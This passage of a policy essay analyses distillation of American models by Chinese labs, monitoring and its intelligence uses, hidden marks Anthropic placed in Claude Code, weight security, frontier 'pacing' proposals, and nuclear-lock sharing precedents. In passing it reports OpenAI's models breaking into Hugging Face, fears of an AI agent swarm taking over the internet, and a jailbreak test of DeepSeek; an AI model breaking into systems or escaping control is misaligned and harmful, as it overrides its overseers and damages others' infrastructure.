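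Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy, since the labs trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission. Fortune (2026) noted alongside Anthropic's complaint that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. The criticism weakens Anthropic's moral position, but it doesn't refute the charge that competitors opened accounts under false names.

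### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these Chinese companies develop models. Helen Toner, who leads a research center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, had told senators in April that it was "far from the only factor". In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she says that Chinese researchers are innovative, and that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but cannot yield a whole model. She lists other losses: an intruder read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a former Google employee was convicted in January 2026 of taking files about AI chips, and hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American labs.

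CNAS thinks distillation matters more, mainly because competent companies would not spend so much effort on something that didn't work. It quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to end "their reliance on shortcuts". But it concedes that nobody can measure the effect from outside, since doing so would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

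Anthropic's figures show that MiniMax could have collected a great deal of data, but they don't show that DeepSeek depended on Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It says that even a third of this, one company's share if the three had split it equally, exceeds by orders of magnitude the 6.4 billion tokens of examples that DeepSeek reportedly used to refine its R1 model. A third would be 8 to 21 times as much. DeepSeek's actual share was under 1 percent of the exchanges. If those were of average length, they contained roughly 1.4 to 3.6 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples did.

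If distillation is one of several causes, the case for intrusive monitoring is weaker than the agencies' account suggests. Toner prefers measures that also catch other misuse, such as hackers using a model to plan attacks.

### From server logs to a rival's network

The measures a defender can take against distillation range from ordinary record keeping to espionage.

| Measure | What the defender does | Example |
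|---|---|---|
| Logging | Records activity on its own servers | Counting requests per account |
| Profiling | Studies what customers ask, how they pay and where they connect from | Software that spots the same prompt across hundreds of accounts |
| Naming | Works out who is behind an account | Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers |
| Passing data on | Gives what it has learned to an intelligence agency | Anthropic shared technical clues with "relevant authorities", which it did not name |
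| Entering a rival's network | Looks for what the rival took | Toner asked whether this kind of approach could help |

As distillers evade detection, a lab has to use methods further down this table. A lab that only counts each account's requests will miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, so it has to link accounts by their payments, timing and wording. Resellers hide the buyer, so the lab then tries to identify the buyer. It can't see requests that reach its model through another company. Amazon's cloud service, for example, promises customers not to show their inputs and outputs to the model's developer. The lab therefore needs help from other companies, and perhaps from the NSA. CNAS wants the NSA to tell labs who is behind anonymous accounts.

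Profiling also flags innocent customers. If 10,000 of a lab's million customers are distillers, and its software catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, it will flag 9,000 distillers and 19,800 innocent customers. A customer can complain if the lab closes their account by mistake, but may never find out if the lab follows the agencies' advice and quietly gives them worse answers. Labs also watch their employees closely, but employees know this and can decide whether to take the job.

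Records that a lab collects to protect itself can be valuable to spies. Anthropic's threat intelligence team gives code numbers to the groups it tracks, as intelligence agencies do. The team's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and gives one operator's online name. Few people would object to exposing that operation, but the NSA could learn as much about a Chinese company from its employees' requests to Claude, and some of those employees are only writing software.

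### When a defensive break-in looks like an attack

The political scientist Ben Buchanan examined the last measure in the table in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), which extends the ideas of Herz and Jervis to computer networks. He argued that governments sometimes break into other countries' networks for defensive reasons, because they can learn most about a coming attack from inside the attacker's systems. Getting in takes time, so they have reason to start long before a crisis. A government that finds an intruder can't tell whether the motive is defensive. An intruder who can read files may later be able to delete or alter them, so the victim has good reason to treat the break-in as preparation for an attack.

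Distillation fits this argument well. Suppose the NSA broke into Alibaba's network to find out whether the company had trained its Qwen models on Claude's answers. It would be searching systems that also hold Alibaba's training methods and perhaps the weights of unreleased models. It could copy these or corrupt the training data. Alibaba's engineers would see only an intrusion into the systems where they build their models, and the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would begin the same way.

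The break-in would also do little for the defender, since it could confirm the distillation but not undo it. The Chinese model would already have learned from the answers, and deleting that model would be sabotage.

Toner only asked whether "defend forward", the US doctrine of stopping attackers near their source, could detect or prevent distillation. The September advisory may already have made Beijing suspicious, because in it the agencies state which Chinese models the American data helped to train, which a lab cannot read directly from its own logs. The agencies may have inferred this from timing, as Anthropic did when it compared MiniMax's traffic with the company's published product plans. But a Chinese official would also consider whether the NSA had found the information on a Chinese network.

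### Five criteria and a worked case

Each measure in the table changes how the defender handles information. Profiling adds what people write to the machine records the defender collects. Passing data on gives it to someone with other purposes, and entering a rival's network means collecting data where the defender has no right to be. How long the defender keeps the data matters in every case, because it can later search old records for a new reason. Five criteria follow from these changes.

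| Criterion | Points to protection | Points to intelligence gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | Accounts that show signs of abuse | Every customer, or people who never used the service |
| Collected where? | On the defender's own servers | On customers' computers or a rival's network |
| Kept how long? | Until the defender has dealt with the abuse | Indefinitely |
| Given to whom? | Other companies facing the same campaign | An agency that also spies |
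| Used for what? | Blocking abuse | Learning about people or a rival's plans |

Anthropic's tracing of the DeepSeek accounts in February gives a mixed result.

To find the suspected distillers' accounts, Anthropic had to screen many other customers' traffic. It also learned something politically sensitive. Some of the requests were for Claude to write versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders that would get past censorship, probably so that DeepSeek could train its models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

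As far as Anthropic describes its methods, its evidence came from records of its own service, information from industry partners and, for Moonshot AI, the public profiles of senior staff. It did not claim to have entered anyone's network.

*Kept how long?* Anthropic did not say.

Anthropic shared technical indicators with other labs, cloud companies and unnamed authorities. It did not say whether the indicators included researchers' names.

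Anthropic used its findings about distillation to improve its defenses, but also to argue for restricting chip exports to China. By watching MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, Anthropic also learned about a competitor's model before its release.

Most of this monitoring is protective. Tracing individual researchers is the hardest part to justify, because a lab can block an account without knowing which employee uses it. A name helps prove which company is responsible, but it can also have consequences for the person. Just Security proposes letting the US government freeze the assets of engineers and researchers who took part in distillation campaigns. If the government adopted this proposal, a lab that passed on names would be helping to decide whom to punish.

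A lab could keep the benefits and reduce the risk by publishing how long it stores customers' requests and refusing to give agencies names without a court order. CNAS also suggests that companies warn each other through a shared forum by exchanging hashes, or digital fingerprints, of suspicious prompts, without showing what customers wrote. Technology companies already do this with terrorist videos. If the same hashes appeared at several companies, the members would know that someone was running a campaign against all of them.

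### The hidden marks in Claude Code

In the summer of 2026 a dispute arose over data that Anthropic collected on its customers' machines. The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that on July 8 China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a serious "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It alleged that the tool could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent. The warning covered the versions Anthropic released between April and late June.

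The database's warning advised users to uninstall those versions or upgrade to a newer one without the code. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes this as an instruction to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, but the warning was narrower because it recommended the latest version. Alibaba had gone further the week before and banned its employees from using Claude Code at work.

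A Reddit user had exposed the code at the end of June, and Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published its main parts. The code ran only when a user had set Claude Code to connect through some address other than Anthropic's own, such as a reseller's or a company's internal gateway. It then checked two things:

1. whether the computer's clock was set to one of two Chinese time zones;
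2. whether the address was on a hidden list of Chinese companies, AI firms and resellers, or contained the name of a Chinese lab such as DeepSeek.

Claude Code recorded the results in the sentence "Today's date is ...", which it sent to the model with each request. For a Chinese time zone, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. For a suspicious address, it replaced the apostrophe with one of three characters that look almost the same. A user would not notice, but Anthropic could read the marks on its servers. The company had also scrambled the list so that a simple search of the program would not reveal it. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, the release notes did not mention the check.

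Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar called it an experiment against unauthorized resellers and distillation. He said the team now had stronger protections and would remove it in the next day's release. Anthropic replied to the Chinese warning that people in China were not supposed to be using Claude Code in the first place, as Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*. It also disputed the word "backdoor", according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide*.

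The database was right that the tool sent information about users without telling them, but it exaggerated how much. A time zone shows that a computer is probably in China but not where in China, and a match with the list may reveal an employer or a reseller but not a person. "Backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, and the published code did not provide one. Thereallo, who criticized Anthropic for hiding the marks, did not consider them malicious.

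Anthropic replied that it had never authorized these users, which explains why it was looking for them but does not justify doing so secretly. The code also marked requests from authorized customers elsewhere if they used a gateway on the list. The code fails the criterion of reach because it inspected settings on people's own computers, whereas a log on Anthropic's servers would meet it. It also fails reciprocity, since American officials would hardly accept a Chinese programming tool that secretly checked for American time zones and the names of American labs.

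The marks offered little protection in return. Thereallo points out that a serious distiller could defeat them by changing the computer's time zone or the gateway's name. Anthropic could have collected the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Distillers would have evaded that just as easily, but other users would have known what the tool was sending, and there would have been no secret for the Chinese database to expose.

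## Guarding weights to keep a national lead or to stop their spread

A public letter in July 2026 defended open-weight models. Anthropic, which had not signed it, responded three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that authoritarian governments might build "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US" and that people might misuse models for "cyberattacks or biological attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

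A lab might guard its model weights to keep a national lead or to stop dangerous models from spreading. The first reason would justify guarding them even if nobody ever misused a model, and the second would do so even if no countries were competing. Because the security measures are the same in both cases, a rival has to infer the reason from what else the lab and its government say and do.

### Two reasons in the same texts

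Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave both reasons for guarding weights in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He complained that American labs were handing China, "on a silver platter", the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. He also warned that terrorists could steal a model and strip out its safeguards, and that any weapons of mass destruction the model invented would "rapidly proliferate to dozens of rogue states".

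Aschenbrenner argued for security mostly as a way to keep the US lead, which he thought would also help with safety. If the US were one or two years ahead, it could spend an extra six months making sure a superintelligent system was under control. With a lead of one or two months, it would have "no room at all to get safety right". He accepted that strict security might slow American research, but preferred a lab working at 90 percent speed to one whose discoveries were all stolen.

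His historical example comes from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept his measurements of graphite secret. A German physicist then measured graphite wrongly and had no published result to check against. Aschenbrenner says this error doomed the German project. Secrecy worked here by leaving an enemy's mistake uncorrected, which is very far from common security. Few people would object in the case of Nazi Germany, but Aschenbrenner's use of the example assumes that the US should treat China the same way.

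*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should prepare for "what the worst people in the world might do" with advanced AI. A coalition, starting with the American and British AI safety institutes, would test models and develop countermeasures. The paper calls this defensive work a "base camp" and distinguishes it from the push to the "summit", AGI, on which it takes no position. The proposal resembles non-offensive defense because a country could build such a base camp without trying to get ahead of anyone.

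But in the same paper, Zelikow and colleagues want to "secure democratic advantage", and they expect the work at the base camp to need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They compare this with vaccine research, which requires scientists to handle dangerous pathogens. The comparison is fair, but a rival that learned of such a model would see it as a weapon, so this part of the plan fails the criterion of separability.

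### US policy since January 2025

In its last days in office, the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The rule exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best published model. Companies based in the US or 18 close allies could hold controlled weights abroad on easier terms than other companies could.

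The exemption for weaker models fits the aim of stopping the spread, since guarding an ability that anyone can download achieves little. The list of allies fits both that aim and the aim of keeping a national lead.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It objected that the rule would hold back American companies and offend the many countries placed in a lower tier. The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, followed in July. It encouraged American developers to publish weights, and told agencies to test models for weapons risks and help labs resist theft. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) quotes the plan's focus on "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", or selling chips, models and software abroad as a package. A government with that aim cares more about which country a capable model comes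 from than about how many people have it.

In June 2026 the government briefly went to the other extreme. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the US (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown lasted about twenty days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

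Neither reason explains the June order well. The US can stay ahead of China without cutting off British and Japanese users. Nationality is also a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal would have kept access.

The White House memorandum of April 2026 and the joint advisory of September, both on distillation, were mainly about protecting the US lead. Yet that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which makes sense only if each country has an interest in the other's safety.

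### Where the two reasons part

Four practical questions separate the aims. The answers in the table are what each aim implies when a government pursues it alone.

| Question | Keeping a lead | Stopping the spread |
|---|---|---|
| May allies hold the weights? | Yes, if they stay on the same side | Yes, if they can guard them |
| Is a rival's security welcome? | Only while the rival is behind | Yes |
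| Are one's own open releases a danger? | Only if they help the rival more than they win users | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
| What ends the policy? | The end of the rivalry | Working countermeasures, or equal models that anyone can get |

*Allies.* Zelikow and colleagues want partners who are "ready, willing, and able" and advise against automatically including the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would control the AI supply chain by "sharing it within the coalition and denying it to those outside it". Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, which makes his coalition less exclusive than an ordinary alliance. But the Chinese government would probably see the entry requirement as a demand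 to change its political system.

In *2028*, Anthropic complains that Chinese labs often publish models whose safeguards anyone can remove. It also observes that these labs now seem to be keeping their best models private. That should slow their spread, but Anthropic treats it as a matter of commercial competition and doesn't welcome it. Its three recommendations are to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and promote American exports, none of which would help a Chinese lab protect its weights from theft.

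Zelikow and colleagues favor a presumption against publishing any frontier model's weights before an independent evaluation. Most of their reasons concern the spread of weights. Nobody can recall a published model, and users can remove its safeguards or train it further on dangerous material. One reason concerns the national lead, since the Chinese military was using Llama 3, an American open model.

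Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reaches the opposite conclusion because it considers only which country leads. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the past year. It argues that if the US restricted its own open models, developers would build on Chinese ones, and China would gain the influence over standards. This is a good argument about influence, but it doesn't address the danger of a model that could teach someone to make a biological weapon.

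A policy of staying ahead has no stopping point. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is still growing. The 2025 rule, by contrast, would have stopped controlling a closed model once someone published a better one. Project Glasswing had a similar limit, because it was meant to repair software before attackers had comparable tools.

Foreign governments can observe most of these choices, even though they can't see inside a guarded data center. They can see which countries get access, which models a lab publishes, and whether the lab's government has said when its controls will end.

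### The case for a democratic lead

Amodei and Anthropic see a lead held by democracies as a protection in itself. They argue that authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. They also argue that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American power grids and other vital systems.

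They argue more generally that close competition tempts developers to skip safety tests and makes governments hesitate to regulate, while a developer with a comfortable lead can wait. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

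Anthropic competes with these labs, but the figures still support its view that it matters who leads. They are weaker evidence that the lead must be large. Under the argument from caution, the leader needs only enough time to test a model properly, which might take months. A two-year lead would give the US far more time than that, and a Chinese planner would ask what the US wanted the extra time for.

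Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He means this as a warning to democracies, but a reader in Beijing could take it as a description of what China would face if American policy succeeded. Jervis described the same dilemma for the British fleet. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* shows that even readers outside China noticed the essay's Cold War tone.

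Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, takes a middle position. He agrees that the US cannot stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough capability to defend themselves and deter aggression. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and what "lead" means when factories, energy and alliances also count. His standard of having enough is easier to combine with non-offensive defense than being far ahead is, because both countries could have enough at once.

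Anthropic also thinks talks with China on safety go best when the US has a large advantage. The September hotline is some evidence that the advantage doesn't need to be large, since most estimates that summer put the American lead at months. However, limits on the models themselves would be much harder to negotiate than a hotline.

### Spending a lead on speed or on caution

Weight security can lengthen a lead by stopping a rival from catching up through theft. The leader can then use the extra time to pull further ahead or to slow down and test its models. In 2026 many people inside the labs began to argue publicly for slowing down.

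On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers wanted the means to slow development if it ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

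The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had made OpenAI pause training and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The headline's dilemma is that each lab might prefer a slower race but loses ground if it slows down alone.

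Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way out in September. He had two reasons for urgency. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
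2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI".

Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in a second essay at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier. He again rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

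Under the proposed speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

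In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used an existing forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about 126 days and a 14-day wait by about 37. The delay would be longer than the wait because each model in the chain would arrive later, but it would be limited because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants the labs to stop altogether.

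Others think even this much is dangerous. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, expects China to benefit. If the US lead were six to nine months, as David Sacks estimated in June, and Chinese labs kept up their pace, a delay of 126 days would use up 46 to 69 percent of that lead, and a delay of 37 days would use up 14 to 20 percent.

In *America First*, mtslive speculates that if Chinese labs depend on American models, a slowdown by American labs alone might slow everyone and leave the lead intact. Nobody has measured this dependence well, and the evidence on distillation suggests that it varies by company.

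These calculations assume that nobody steals the weights. A thief who copied a new model on the first day of a 60-day wait could use it for AI research two months before its owner did. Aschenbrenner was therefore right that caution requires good security. But security doesn't make the owner cautious, because a lab with perfect security can also race ahead without fear of losing its work.

### What Beijing could see

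China's government would have trouble telling a cautious American lab from a fast one, because the wait takes place inside the lab.

The sentence that Häggström quotes from the pledge would also allow Anthropic to lend a new model to the NSA during the 14 days, which may be what a rival fears most. In it, the company promises only not to use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" in that time.

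Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verification, and Anthropic has begun working with them. They could satisfy American regulators and other American labs. A Chinese official would have less reason to trust an American evaluator, and a Chinese evaluator with an employee's access is the kind of insider that weight security is supposed to keep out. Both governments might accept evaluators from a neutral country if those evaluators could not copy anything and reported only whether the lab had kept its promise.

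Even a verified wait would be a weak signal, because a government planning to dominate AI could easily spare 14 days. The Soviet cuts of 1988 were a stronger signal because a government planning an attack would not have wanted to make them. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the wait to hurt the company much.

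Amodei's third step also sends a mixed message. In the second essay, he wants the US to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". One reason to keep the controls is that lifting them first would give up a bargaining chip. To Beijing, however, the proposal looks like an invitation to slow down together, made by a country that intends to keep China behind.

A commitment would be more convincing if a government that cared only about its lead would be reluctant to make it. For example, a law could require labs to use half of any lead for testing. A lab eight months ahead would then wait four months, and better security would give it more time for tests while letting it pull away less quickly than it would without the law. Washington and Beijing would argue about the size of the lead, as the Cold War alliances argued about how to compare tanks. Other commitments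 would be easier to observe. The US could announce in advance what would end its controls on a model, share software fixes with Chinese users, and say publicly that it wants Chinese labs to guard their own dangerous models well.

### Whether pacing serves the leading firms

Anthropic, which proposed these rules, has a lot to gain from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race encourages recklessness, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself even if Amodei's concern is sincere. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that by December the proposals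 had been poorly received outside Anthropic.

The criticism applies to some parts of the plan more than others. Export controls and action against distillation weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and expensive security standards are easier for a rich company to meet than for a new one. Anthropic's version of the waiting period, by contrast, applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same wording would slow the leader while a company that was catching up could use its new models immediately. Embedded evaluators also expose a lab's failures to outsiders, which no company would choose merely to look good.

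Zelikow and colleagues foresaw part of this problem in 2024. They thought that a few companies might naturally come to control frontier AI, and that governments would have to rely on those companies for defense. In return, they wanted rules to stop the chosen companies from using public support to gain an unfair advantage. The US had done this in earlier industries by limiting which other businesses a firm could own. Such limits would also make it easier for a foreign government to believe that security rules were meant for security.

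## Sharing nuclear weapon safeguards with rivals as a precedent for weight protection

If a government wants to keep dangerous models from spreading, it benefits when its rival's labs are hard to steal from, so it has a reason to help secure them. The US faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. Between 1961 and 2007, it considered sharing safeguards with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia, and did so with two of them.

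### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into or attached to a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm or launch the weapon without entering a code, which higher command must release to the crew. The earliest PALs were little more than combination locks. Later ones encrypt settings that the weapon needs in order to detonate properly, so bypassing the lock does not produce a nuclear explosion. Some weapons also wreck themselves, without a nuclear blast, if someone tampers with them.

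The US developed the locks because it kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries, where a few guards might be all that kept a foreign pilot from using a bomb. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons assigned to NATO.

A state has good reason to want its enemy to have these locks too. A missile that a Soviet officer fired without permission would have killed as many Americans as one fired on orders from Moscow, and Washington might have taken it for the start of a war. A terrorist with a stolen warhead could choose any target. With the locks in place, the enemy's government can still use its weapons whenever it decides to.

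PALs therefore do well on three of the four questions. They act only on the owner's weapons, they can't harm anyone, and the owner would be glad if its rival had them too. They do badly on the fourth, visibility, because the lock is inside a warhead that foreigners may not open.

A permissive action link (PAL) stops people from using a weapon they already hold, whereas most weight security stops them from getting a copy of the model weights. Encryption is the closest equivalent to a PAL, since a stolen file is useless without the key.

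### Four attempts at sharing

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used interviews and archives to study why the US shared nuclear safeguards with some rivals and not others. He concluded that it depended on how complex the safeguard was. A government can share a simple safeguard by describing it. Sharing a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together and trust each other. Much of what they know is unwritten, and a lock that is part of a warhead can't be explained in detail without revealing something about the warhead's design and weak points.

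| Case | Safeguard | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Slight | The US shared the idea |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | New and limited | The US did not share PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Almost none | The US withheld PALs but gave simpler help |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | The two countries exchanged warhead safeguards |

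*Soviet Union.* In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech. American officials hoped that Moscow would copy them. At that stage there was little to share beyond the idea, and Soviet engineers could build a combination lock without help. The Soviet Union later had coded locks too, but it may have developed them for its own reasons.

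Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in permissive action links (PALs), and sharing them would not have created a new nuclear power, because China already had nuclear weapons. But by the 1990s a modern PAL was closely tied to the warhead's design. The two countries' weapons laboratories also did not begin a formal exchange until 1994, and it lasted five years.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of one of its weapons. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that the US had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, including on helicopters and nuclear detectors. The US decided against providing permissive action links (PALs). The Pakistanis feared that American equipment in their warheads might contain a secret switch that could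 disable them.

Russian engineers, by contrast, had begun to build trust with their American counterparts before the two sides discussed safeguards. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests on site in 1988, and the heads of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in early 1992. The two governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security in 1994. Rules agreed in advance let the scientists discuss procedures and general techniques without handing over weapon designs.

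RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary that applies the PAL precedent to AI, interprets the record similarly. It also partly attributes the Soviet success to earlier contact between experts, and says a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan even though circumstances favored sharing. The simplicity of the locks seems to better explain the success in the early 1960s. Scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash conferences then, but there was nothing like the laboratory visits of the 1990s.

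### Politics as a rival explanation

The US shared the idea of permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, but refused to give PALs to Pakistan when Pakistan was a partner against al-Qaeda. The most obvious alternative explanation, that governments help friends and not enemies, therefore doesn't fit these cases.

Another possibility is that the US shares safeguards where it sees the greatest danger of a country losing control of its weapons. This fits Russia after the Soviet collapse but not Pakistan, where American fears of theft were acute.

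Law explains part of the record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear powers it recognizes from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan is not one of the five, so American lawyers could see supplying a lock for a Pakistani warhead as forbidden help. The treaty was a much smaller obstacle to sharing safeguards with China, which is a recognized power.

Domestic politics ended the contacts with China in 1999, but that doesn't explain why five years of contacts had produced no agreement on PALs. Five years may have been too short.

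Ding's theory fits these cases better than its rivals do, but the cases don't isolate the effect of contact between engineers, because contact depends on politics. Russian laboratories opened to outsiders when Russia was short of money and on good terms with Washington. Pakistani engineers lacked such contact partly because the US had imposed sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear program. Four cases with a single giver are too few to show whether trust between engineers caused the sharing or friendlier relations between governments produced both. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that in these cases the US shared complex safeguards only where engineers already knew each other.

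### Laboratory work with Russia and China

The largest program between former enemies protected the material for bombs. The breakup of the Soviet Union left plutonium and highly enriched uranium poorly protected at many sites, and from 1994 the US Department of Energy worked with the Russian nuclear ministry to secure them. They strengthened fences and doors, installed detectors that sound an alarm when someone carries nuclear material through a gate, and set up inventories so that staff could tell if anything was missing.

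Most of this technology was ordinary. The hard part was getting Russian officials to admit Americans to secret sites, and getting guards and managers to use the equipment properly afterward. The Stanley Center's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation* calls the work a success, along with a more limited American effort in China, but it attributes the better security in all three countries to their own efforts as well as joint ones. Most of the joint work with Russia stopped at the end of 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

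In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Siegfried Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, traces the contacts with China to the political opening of the early 1970s. He remembers China as a latecomer eager to learn and the US as eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. The weapons laboratories joined in 1994, and in July 1998 they demonstrated at an institute in Beijing how to guard and count nuclear material.

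The exchange collapsed the following year. In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads and that Chinese spies were targeting the laboratories. Scholars at Stanford disputed much of the report that December, but by then contact with Chinese weapons scientists had become a political liability for any American laboratory. The Cox Report was probably not the only cause of the collapse, since Beijing had also broken off arms control talks after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May.

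The two countries later resumed work on a less sensitive subject, the protection of civilian nuclear material. They agreed in 2011 to build a training center outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes projects between 2014 and 2020 that included security against nuclear terrorism and built on the scientists' long-standing relationships. Rivalry has since derailed the official contacts too, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security. In July 2026, NTI helped bring experts from both countries together at the training center, without their governments.

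AI labs have few relationships like these. They also resemble the weapons laboratories of 1999 in that American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying the AI labs' models. A single spying case could end an exchange on weight security before the participants learned to trust each other.

### What could cross the border

RAND's commentary explains why AI safety techniques are hard to share. A method for training a model to give answers that people rate highly works for any values, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train models to carry them out. Research on the inner workings of models has occasionally suggested more efficient designs. Weight protection is safer to share in this respect, because securing a server doesn't make the model on it more capable.

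Ding's distinction between simple and complex safeguards gives a way to sort the protections.

| Protection | How a rival could get it | What the giver might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Few copies, short access lists | A published rule | Nothing |
| Two people for every critical operation | A published rule | Nothing |
| A cap on outgoing data | A published rule and some arithmetic | Nothing, if its own cap stays private |
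| A scale of security levels | A published standard | The general plan of its defenses |
| Detection of intruders | An exchange of detection rules | Which intrusions it would miss |
| Confidential computing | Joint engineering and testing | Flaws in its chips |
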